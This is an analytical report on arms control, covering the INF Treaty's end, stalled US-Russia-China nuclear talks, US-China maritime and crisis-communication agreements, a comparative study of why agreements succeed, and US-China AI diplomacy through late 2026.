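The United States struggled to respond to Russia's violation. In 1987 it had Pershing II missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders badly wanted removed, but when it accused Russia in 2014 it had nothing similar to offer or threaten. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish research institute, argues that Washington is generally "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between the accusation and the American withdrawal support this complaint. But withdrawal was also a weak punishment.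 Russia had objected to the treaty before it began testing the prohibited missile, so the withdrawal released it from limits it already disliked. Moscow at first said it would not deploy missiles banned by the treaty in any region unless the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August 2025.

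## Talks with China that failed or only partly held, 1998 to 2026

China's missiles were one reason the United States left the INF Treaty, and both Trump administrations have tried without success to bring China into a nuclear agreement. Since 1998, American and Chinese officers have also been discussing how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, with somewhat better results.

These talks are a useful test of what made the American and Soviet agreements possible. In most of those agreements, each side had leverage because it had something the other wanted to stop. The two forces were also roughly equal, both governments feared the same war or accident, and they agreed on what they were regulating.

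### Empty seats in Vienna

In 2019 Trump told his officials to seek a nuclear agreement with both Russia and China. New START, which limited American and Russian deployed long-range warheads, was due to expire in February 2021. The administration was reluctant to extend it without China, but China refused to join the talks. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, Trump's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, published a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty seats. A few weeks later Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, but he did not expect that to happen.

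The gap was large. The table gives estimates by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) reports the latest ones. The totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| | January 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,800 | 5,042 |
| China | 320 | 620 |
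| American warheads for each Chinese one | 18 | 8 |

Washington also had little leverage over Beijing. Billingslea boasted that the United States knew how to win an arms race by outspending its rival, but China was not trying to match the American arsenal. China also had no treaty limits to lose, so the threat to let New START expire worried Beijing far less than Moscow. The United States had nothing to trade away that was comparable to the missiles that had made Reagan's zero option attractive to Moscow.

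In October 2020 Putin proposed extending New START for a year without conditions. The Trump administration also wanted both countries to freeze their total number of warheads, including short-range and stored ones that the treaty did not limit. Moscow agreed to a one-year freeze if Washington made no further demands. But American officials first wanted to settle what counted as a warhead and how to check the numbers, which is hard because satellites cannot see inside storage bunkers. The two governments had not reached an agreement by the time Trump left office.

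Joe Biden and Putin extended New START by five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The treaty allowed one extension, so Biden did not need new Senate approval. The extension kept limits that both sides already accepted. The freeze would have required new verification methods, and an agreement with China would have required a third government's consent.

### Why a small nuclear force resists limits

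China's stated reason is convenient but also serious. If the three countries each halved their arsenals, the United States would keep 2,521 warheads and China 310, so China would have accepted permanent inferiority. If they instead agreed on 1,000 each, China could add 380 while the United States gave up four-fifths of its warheads, and American hawks would point out that Russia and China together had 2,000. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) describes a conflict between three sets of contradictory goals. When only two countries were negotiating, equal numbers were at least an obvious basis for agreement.

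A freeze at current levels is no easier, because China is behind, as the Soviet Union was when it rejected one in 1967.

Inspections are also riskier for a small force, and China has long relied on secrecy to protect its own. If inspections revealed enough for an attacker to destroy nine-tenths of a country's warheads, the United States would still have about 500, but China would have only 62, and American missile defences might stop some of those. Any inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may therefore also make an attack tempting, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

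The two governments also do not fully agree on what an agreement should regulate. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has asked the other nuclear powers to promise the same. The United States makes no such promise and wants limits on the number of weapons and more openness about those numbers. Bonin's *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016) argues that nuclear rivals' willingness to limit their weapons depends on how hostile they are and how similarly they think about those weapons, as well as on the balance of forces. Its chapter on China and the United States is titled "Dually Reinforcing Asymmetry".

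Rough equality was therefore the main condition missing in 2020, and Washington lacked the leverage to compensate. China's build-up has since narrowed the gap. If equality matters as much as the Cold War record suggests, an agreement may become easier once China has more warheads, but that would be too late for anyone who wants an agreement to prevent the build-up.

### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin then offered to keep respecting them after the treaty expired, to allow time for a new agreement. Trump turned him down, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump promised "a better agreement", and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would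 include China.

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House said that Trump wanted three-way negotiations (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). Three weeks later Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, gave much the same answer as Fu Cong had in 2020. She said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage", because its force was nowhere near the size of the American or Russian one (孟, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026).

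Trump, Xi and Putin nevertheless discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated an old formula, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration set no limits and no date for the dialogue to begin.

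Reagan and Gorbachev had first endorsed that formula in 1985, and all three countries had repeated it in January 2022, along with Britain and France. These five countries have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such agreements, called the new dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient". In Shenzhen, all three leaders acknowledged a shared danger, but their countries had also done so in 2022 and no limits followed.

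There were two small signs of movement. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission is weak evidence of a change, given what Mao Ning had said a month earlier. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had said they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Beijing may not have meant this as an offer, and by SIPRI's count such a cut would still leave the United States with nearly five times as many warheads as China. But by setting a condition, China would at least be discussing the terms of an agreement.

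Trump said the obstacle was partly on his own side. He told Reuters on the flight home that giving up half of a large arsenal was "hard to do psychologically", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Averre that Trump "really hates nuclear weapons" and has since the 1980s. He resembles Reagan in this, and his reputation as a hawk would probably help him get a treaty through the Senate. So the talks have failed for some reason other than the lack of a hawk who would like to sign.

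Washington might have more leverage now than in 2020. Trump has proposed a missile defence system called Golden Dome, and missile defences threaten a small nuclear force more than a large one, so China would have good reason to want limits on it. But Trump may be no more willing to trade it away than Reagan was with SDI.

### A consultation agreement and a collision

In October 1994 aircraft from the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent fighters to meet them. American officials wanted something like the 1972 agreement with the Soviet navy. In January 1998 they got the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular meetings about safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct.

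On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 nautical miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. China released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. China returned the plane in pieces that summer.

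Each government blamed the other's pilot, much as Washington and Moscow had blamed each other after the *Walker* collisions in 1967. But Beijing also said that the American plane should not have been spying so close to China, however safely it flew.

Under the law of the sea, a country controls fishing and mining up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign military ships and aircraft may operate in this zone outside the 12-mile territorial sea. China argues that surveillance there threatens its security and that it has a right to object. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement could leave such questions aside because both navies wanted to operate near each other on the high seas. In the talks with China, Washington wanted rules for how encounters should happen, while Beijing wanted fewer encounters.

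### Why China has no Incidents at Sea Agreement

This disagreement also affects the incentives. Harassment at sea gained the Soviet navy little, but if Chinese pilots make surveillance flights dangerous enough, Washington may move the flights farther from the coast or cancel some, which is what Beijing wants. Detailed safety rules would make the flights less risky and so easier to continue. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to giving a seat belt to someone who is speeding.

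Unlike the Soviet navy in 1972, China had little surveillance of its own to protect in 2001, because its ships and aircraft seldom operated near the United States. Beijing also disliked the Cold War model because it implied that China and the United States were enemies.

Some American hawks also opposed an agreement. Pedrozo, the retired Navy lawyer, thought well of the 1972 agreement but argued in 2012 against copying it with China. He thought one would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned, since it was not a global force like the Soviet navy, and that Beijing would use the meetings to press for restrictions on American surveillance. He also thought China needed to follow the existing international safety rules for ships and aircraft before anyone wrote more.

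The argument about status is weaker now that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, but the argument about surveillance has held up better. At maritime safety talks in Hawaii in November 2025, Chinese officers criticised American patrols and flights in the Taiwan Strait and South China Sea, according to Particle.news' *U.S., China Wrap Hawaii Maritime Talks, Set 2026 MMCA Follow-Up*. But Soviet officers had used their yearly meetings with the Americans in the same way, and the Americans kept refusing their demands.

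China may come to want rules on encounters at sea for the same reasons the Soviet navy did. In 2014 it sent a surveillance ship to watch an American-led exercise from inside the US exclusive economic zone off Hawaii, although it objects to American ships doing the same in its own zone. The more China sends ships on such missions, the more it has to lose if navies harass each other.

### The rules of 2014

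In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi announced two memorandums of understanding. Under the first, each military would notify the other of major activities, such as new defence policies and large exercises. The second set rules for ships that meet at sea, and the two governments added rules for aircraft in September 2015. Earlier in 2014 both navies had accepted a code for unplanned encounters, which 21 Pacific countries adopted at a meeting in Qingdao, China.

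Like the rules of 1972, these include safe distances, agreed signals and warnings against simulated attacks. But they are voluntary, and they do not settle whether American forces may operate near China. They also apply to the armed forces, but China often uses its coast guard and fishing boats to confront other countries' ships. In 2009, for example, two trawlers were among the five Chinese vessels that surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* south of Hainan.

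The record since then has been mixed. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials then reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules did not change during this time, so political decisions in Beijing probably explain the rise and fall better. The Pentagon counted only Chinese behaviour as American crews saw it, but even a large error would be unlikely to account for such a big change.

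The agreement with Moscow had a stronger effect because both navies changed their behaviour after complaints. When a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in June 2023, Beijing accused Washington of "provoking risk" by sending ships near its shores, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). Because Beijing objected to the ships' presence, officers had nothing further to discuss about seamanship.

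### Channels that close in a crisis

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island and cancelled several sets of talks with the US military, including the maritime safety meetings. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a working telephone link.

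Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore high-level military contacts. That month their officials held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control, but China declined to continue those talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The US Navy kept up its yearly reviews with the Soviet navy even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Beijing has treated military talks more as a favour it can withdraw, and withdrawing them is an easy way to punish Washington over Taiwan. Both governments say they fear an accidental war. But if China's leaders think uncertainty makes American commanders more cautious, they have less reason to keep the channels open. Both sides faced the danger of accidental war in 2022, but they did not agree that it required them to keep talking.

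Kurt Campbell, Biden's deputy secretary of state, wrote in 2025 that China had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road" (quoted in The Watch). He was describing American frustration rather than giving a full history, since the 2014 memorandums contain such rules.

### The memorandum of September 2026

Contacts have become more regular during Trump's second term. In November 2025 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the two countries would set up military channels (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). Hegseth joined Trump's state visit to Beijing in 2026, and the South China Morning Post called him the first American defence chief in decades to accompany a president on such a trip. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted Chinese naval officers in Honolulu that May for talks under the 1998 agreement.

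In July a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy that the United States was "actively repairing a once broken" military channel. Robson (2026) also quotes the security analyst Paul Buchanan, who thinks Trump's tougher trade policy helped by showing resolve: "Power respects power." The sequence fits the leverage argument, but it fits other explanations too. Trump and Xi were also extending a trade truce and wanted successful summits, which gave both a reason to approve military agreements that required few concessions.

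After Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments said that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would do so "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also announced a separate channel for AI incidents at the same time. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two leaders.

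US and Chinese military officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed further communication channels and how to make contact quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry referred to avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither readout announced a finished text.

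This time the delay may have come from Washington. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) summarises a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks, although negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. The summit ended without an announced signing, and the two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum by early December.

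A crisis memorandum commits Beijing to much less than an Incidents at Sea Agreement would. China can promise to answer the telephone without accepting that American planes have a right to be off Hainan, and neither country has to be equal to the other or give up a weapon. The promise will be hard to keep in the next dispute over Taiwan, when Beijing will want to punish Washington and will have to decide whether to leave the channel open.

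## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American and Chinese officers have tried to regulate much the same behaviour as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did, with weaker results, so the subject of an agreement alone cannot explain its success. The table compares the six cases on the conditions that mattered most.

| Case | Danger or cost both felt | Leverage in hand | Counterpart able to deliver | Cover at home | Support from the armed forces | Narrow, countable subject | Way of checking | What each side gave up |
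|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to China, 1972 | Soviet power | Each could make Moscow nervous | Mao | Nixon's record, plus secrecy | Chinese marshals in favour, Pentagon kept out | No | Troops leaving Taiwan were easy to see | US: forces on Taiwan, in time. China: an early settlement of Taiwan |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Cost of the arms race | Safeguard (weak), Soviet launcher building | Brezhnev | Nixon's record, plus new weapons | Pentagon, in return for new weapons | Launchers and defence sites | Satellites | Both: nationwide missile defences. USSR: more submarines |
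| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions that might escalate | Each could harass the other | Both navies | Little needed | Strong on both sides | Narrow, but no numbers | Crews could see violations | Both: harassment |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Nuclear war in Europe | US missiles in Europe, SS-20s | Gorbachev | Reagan's record | Soviet generals split between the Pershing II and the Oka | Every missile in one range band | Inspectors and satellites | US: 846 missiles. USSR: 1,846 |
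| Three-way nuclear talks, 2019–26 | Nuclear war, at least in words | Little over China | Probably Xi, but unwilling | Trump's record | Unclear | No agreed ratio | None agreed | Nothing |
| US–China encounter agreements, 1998–2015 | Collisions, though risk also helps Beijing | Little over China | Yes, but contacts stop over Taiwan | Little needed | Mixed | Narrow, but omits coast guard and fishing boats | Crews can see violations | Little, since the rules are voluntary |

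### Conditions for signing

In all four successes, both governments felt some danger or cost. Before SALT I, part of the cost was political. Cameron describes growing discontent in both blocs in the late 1960s over the burden of the Cold War, which weakened Washington and Moscow at home and among their allies. But Trump, Xi and Putin also say they fear nuclear war, so a shared danger is not enough to produce an agreement. It is a weaker incentive to agree when one side benefits from it, as Beijing does if fear of a collision keeps American planes away from its coast.

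Leverage separates the successes from the failures better. In every success, each side could offer or stop something the other cared about, while Washington had little such leverage over Beijing in either set of later talks. Leverage doesn't explain everything, since Gorbachev gave up the Oka missile when the United States had no equivalent, and American missiles in Europe had won no such concession in 1984.

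An agreement seems to require a rival leader who can carry it out, but that isn't enough, since Xi could probably impose a limit on his own forces if he wanted one. Political cover at home matters less than the saying "only Nixon could go to China" suggests. Trump has that cover but no nuclear agreement with China, while Obama got New START through the Senate without it by making concessions.

Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that American leaders usually have to give the military other weapons in return for its endorsement of an agreement. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were a way to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". But Nixon went to China without consulting the Pentagon, and Gorbachev overruled his generals on the Oka missile. Military support is therefore necessary mainly for agreements that legislators, or the officers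 themselves, can block.

Having something to count mattered only for agreements that limited weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require counting anything, and the Shanghai Communiqué covered the whole relationship between the United States and China. In the three-way nuclear talks, however, the lack of an acceptable ratio of weapons has been a serious obstacle.

Each successful agreement also had a way of checking compliance that suited the stakes. The encounters with China show that this is not enough on its own. Crews can see violations just as easily in those encounters, but the two governments disagree about whether American ships should be in the area at all.

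The last column may be the most important. In three of the four successes, neither side gave up much that it both badly wanted and could realistically have kept. The INF Treaty was the exception, and it depended more on the other conditions: missiles already in place, a new Soviet leader and inspectors. A nuclear limit acceptable to Washington would probably require China to stop a build-up that is well under way, with most of those conditions missing.

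### Why some agreements lasted longer

Good checks can persuade a suspicious government to sign an agreement, but they do not keep the agreement worthwhile. The INF Treaty had the strictest checks of these cases and lasted 31 years, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted 54 years without inspectors.

Changes in third countries damaged the other three. The Soviet collapse removed the main reason for American and Chinese friendship. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* describes how the Clinton administration negotiated small changes to how the ABM Treaty was interpreted, until North Korea's improving missiles made this unworkable. China's missiles helped end the INF Treaty. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has largely escaped this problem because keeping clear of Russian ships does not weaken the US Navy against China.

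Perkovich adds that a treaty has to stay roughly fair as forces change, because a government that falls behind under it will be tempted to cheat or leave. He observes that Russia has tended to cheat and the United States to withdraw. The United States left the ABM Treaty even though Russia was complying with it.

Governments also have to be willing to act on violations. In *Showing "Tough Love" in Demythologizing Arms Control* (2025), Christopher Ford, who served in the first Trump administration, recalls that Britain, France and Germany were slow to admit that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, apparently because they feared that doing so would end it. The United States withdrew more than ten years after the first illegal test, a delay he calls "disgracefully long". Naval officers could act on violations more easily because they could complain about a dangerous manoeuvre without threatening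 the whole agreement.

### Thirty-seven pairs of leaders

Comparing famous successes is a poor way to find causes. Suppose a condition is present in three-quarters of all negotiations and has no effect on them. It will still appear in all four successes about 32 per cent of the time, so about two of seven such conditions should do so by chance. The two disappointing cases help, but both involve China, so anything peculiar to China will look like a cause of failure.

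Bonin reduces this problem by including rivals that signed nothing. His study covers nuclear-armed rivals from 1949 to 2010: the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), China, India and Pakistan. Each of the 37 cases is a period of more than a year in which the same two leaders faced each other, such as Nixon and Brezhnev or Nixon and Mao.

Bonin uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions tend to accompany an outcome. Each case is scored between 0 and 1 on every condition, because conditions such as a balance of forces can be partly met. The outcome score ranges from 0 for no arms control to 1 for reductions, with 0.6 for measures that restrain nuclear weapons or make them more transparent. The five conditions are the nuclear balance, the conventional balance, recent hostility and two kinds of similarity in nuclear doctrine: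 whether the rivals have the same policy on using nuclear weapons first, and whether they plan to use them with similar flexibility.

To test whether a condition is necessary for arms control, Bonin takes the smaller of the condition score and the arms control score in each case, adds these up and divides by the total of the arms control scores. The result is 1 if the arms control score never exceeds the condition score. For the nuclear balance, it is 11.4 ÷ 13.8, or 0.83, which is the highest of the five conditions but below the usual standard of 0.9.

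By the same scores, 15 of the 37 pairs had roughly balanced nuclear forces (a score of at least 0.6), and 14 of those 15 also scored at least 0.6 on arms control. Only two of the other 22 pairs scored that high on arms control: Eisenhower and Khrushchev, and Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Bonin finds five combinations that go with arms control. The last column gives how consistently they do so, with 1 as a perfect fit.

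| Nuclear balance | Conventional balance | Recent hostility | Nuclear doctrines | Examples | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High or low | Similar in flexibility, different on first use | Reagan–Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush–Gorbachev | 1.00 |
| Yes | Yes | Low | Similar on first use | Nixon–Brezhnev | 1.00 |
| Yes | Yes or no | Low | Similar on both | Clinton–Yeltsin, George W. Bush–Putin | 0.97 |
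| Yes | No | High | Different on both | Vajpayee–Sharif, Singh–Musharraf (India and Pakistan) | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | High | Similar on first use, different in flexibility | Eisenhower–Khrushchev, Kennedy–Khrushchev | 0.79 |

Bonin calls the two combinations with high hostility and little agreement on doctrine "hostile stabilization". Rivals close to war may accept modest measures because they fear it, but they don't make deep cuts. The most ambitious agreements came when the two sides were roughly equal in nuclear and conventional strength and agreed at least partly on what nuclear weapons were for.

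Low hostility by itself did not lead to arms control. Carter and Deng Xiaoping had the lowest possible hostility score, as did several pairs of Russian and Chinese leaders, but none of these pairs agreed to nuclear limits. They had unequal arsenals and little reason to fear each other.

The 37 cases behind these results are not fully independent. Fifteen of them pair an American leader with a Soviet or Russian one, and Bonin gives leaders partial credit for keeping treaties their predecessors signed. Treaties also helped maintain the nuclear balance, so part of the relationship may reflect the effect of arms control on the balance. The study counts only nuclear arms control, so it scores Nixon's opening to China as zero.

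The nuclear balance still looks like a serious obstacle for the three-way talks. By SIPRI's 2026 figures, China has about 12 per cent as many warheads as the United States. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* quotes a Pentagon forecast that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030, but even 1,000 would be about a fifth of the current American total. China would need roughly 3,000 to reach a ratio of 0.6. Bonin compares missiles and bombers for rivals this far apart, so the figure is only a rough guide.

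### Whether leaders matter more than conditions

In Bonin's data, nine American presidents, from Johnson to Obama, dealt with both Moscow and Beijing, and all nine scored higher on arms control with Moscow. Nixon scored 0.8 with Brezhnev and zero with Mao, and Reagan scored 1 with Gorbachev and zero with Deng. Each president had the same reputation at home whichever rival he dealt with, so the gap is strong evidence that a hawk in the White House is not enough to produce arms control.

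Reagan's two Soviet pairings suggest instead that the leader matters. Bonin scores his pairing with Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov the same as his pairing with Gorbachev on both military balances and both kinds of doctrine, and hostility was only slightly lower in the second. Yet Reagan merely kept to inherited limits in the first and signed the INF Treaty in the second. Conditions explain fairly well why American presidents reached nuclear agreements with Moscow and not with Beijing, but not why this treaty came in 1987 rather than 1983. Vaynman's argument about upheaval in a rival state partly reconciles the two views, since it counts a change of leader as one of the conditions.

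The record of hawks is hard to interpret because they may hold office more often when tension is high. If so, they face harder negotiations than doves do, and their successes are more impressive than they look. But tension that has peaked is likely to fall whoever is in power, so a hawk elected in a crisis may get credit for a thaw that would also have happened under a dove. Reagan, for example, took office a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations had plenty of room to improve. Doves are also more eager to negotiate, so their record probably includes more negotiations that nobody could have completed.

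### The hawkish case against arms control

Some hawks think no one should be pursuing arms control with rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to change the existing order and so do not share Washington's goal of "stability" as it defines the term. The institute published a much longer version of this argument in August 2026.

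Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, starts from the idea that countries arm because they are hostile, not the other way round. On this view, a hostile government will not give up weapons it needs for its aims. Once the hostility ends, it needs fewer weapons and a treaty adds little. Dodge takes this argument from the strategist Colin Gray, who concluded that arms control capable of solving a country's security problems is "either impossible or unimportant".

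Dodge's second argument is that treaties restrain democracies more than dictatorships. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, but built it at 41,700. British officials did not fully accept this until well after the Royal Navy had sunk it. In the first years after the First World War, the Allies had almost unlimited access to German sites and plenty of evidence of violations, but did not enforce the rules. She thinks elected leaders are reluctant to admit that a treaty is failing when they have promised voters it will make them safer.

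She also points out that the number of Soviet strategic warheads roughly quadrupled between 1972 and 1985, despite SALT. She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without treaties of the kind it usually signs. Peters reaches a similar practical conclusion in *Arms Control After New START*, written for the Heritage Foundation, which argues that for now the United States should build the forces it needs and not worry about arms control.

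The argument about enforcement is the strongest of these, and the INF Treaty's last decade supports it. The growth in Soviet warheads is weaker evidence, because SALT I limited only missile launchers and the Soviet Union could add warheads without cheating.

Gray's formula is hard to test, because a critic of arms control can dismiss any agreement between enemies as unimportant and claim that any important agreement came after the hostility had ended. Bonin addresses this by measuring hostility separately, based on military disputes over the previous ten years. India and Pakistan had the highest score of all 37 pairs in 1998 and 1999, yet they still agreed on some nuclear restraint. Bonin accepts that Gray is right about large reductions. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement was also modest, and in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War, it helped to stop Soviet harassment of American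 ships. Because that harassment could have led to a naval battle, the agreement seems important despite its modest scope.

Perkovich argues instead that arms control and political relations improve each other. The INF Treaty partly supports both Perkovich and Dodge. Washington offered the central bargain in 1981 and had to wait for Gorbachev, as Dodge's argument would predict. But many American officials still distrusted Gorbachev when Reagan signed, and the inspections gave them a way to test his intentions that they would otherwise have lacked.

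Christopher Ford shares many of Dodge's complaints but thinks that arms control can be useful when governments do it well. He quotes a late colleague's warning to American negotiators, "if you want it bad, you get it bad". Dodge herself proposes a team of critics to advise on every negotiation, and wants Congress to make the administration say in advance how it would respond to likely violations. Both proposals assume that some agreements could be worth signing.

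## What the United States and China have agreed about AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have held official talks on AI only since 2024. By early December 2026 they had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents also agreed on a principle for military AI.

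The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or to any way for either side to check what the other is building. Their commitments appear in summaries that each government wrote on its own, so they create no legal duty, and the two summaries differ in places.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans were mostly technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. A diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format before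 Biden left office.

The talks seem to have stalled because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. Washington wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models without reopening its export controls, which keep the best American chips out of China and were Beijing's main grievance. The talks on encounters at sea had stumbled on a similar disagreement, because one side wanted safer encounters and the other wanted fewer.

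On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It was easy to make because the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and had asked China to match it. The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI interpret radar warnings or recommend a response.

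### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and agreed that their governments should open a dialogue. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, seems to have helped put the subject on the agenda. But the two sides signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

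The talks became more specific in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's state visit. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

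Both governments published results at the end of the visit. The Chinese wording below comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
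|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

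"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but since September the Trump administration has used it for advanced AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text, published a day later, does not use it.

The difference in terms could matter for the channel because an American official might take "SI incident" to mean one involving the most powerful models, while the Chinese wording could cover a fault in any AI system. The two governments could settle this by defining "incident," but neither text does.

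### Trump's guardrail and Bessent's channel

While Bessent was negotiating, Trump was rejecting new limits on AI. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he said, presumably meaning the Department of Justice could prosecute people who misused the technology. He had also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

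The two American positions can be reconciled. A warning channel doesn't slow down any American company, so a president who cares most about staying ahead can accept it. The US Navy accepted the 1972 rules at sea for much the same reason. But if Trump believes any restraint helps China, he is unlikely to let the channel develop into a limit.

Bessent went somewhat further than the September texts in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Exchanging testing methods could make models safer in both countries, but it would not oblige anyone to run the tests,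 show the other government the results or hold back a model that failed.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed about AI vary widely. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported Trump saying they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition.

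The official Chinese account is more modest. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement. In the same readout, Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. There is no mention of guardrails or military AI. The readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for what both governments call "constructive strategic stability", and that plan might eventually cover AI.

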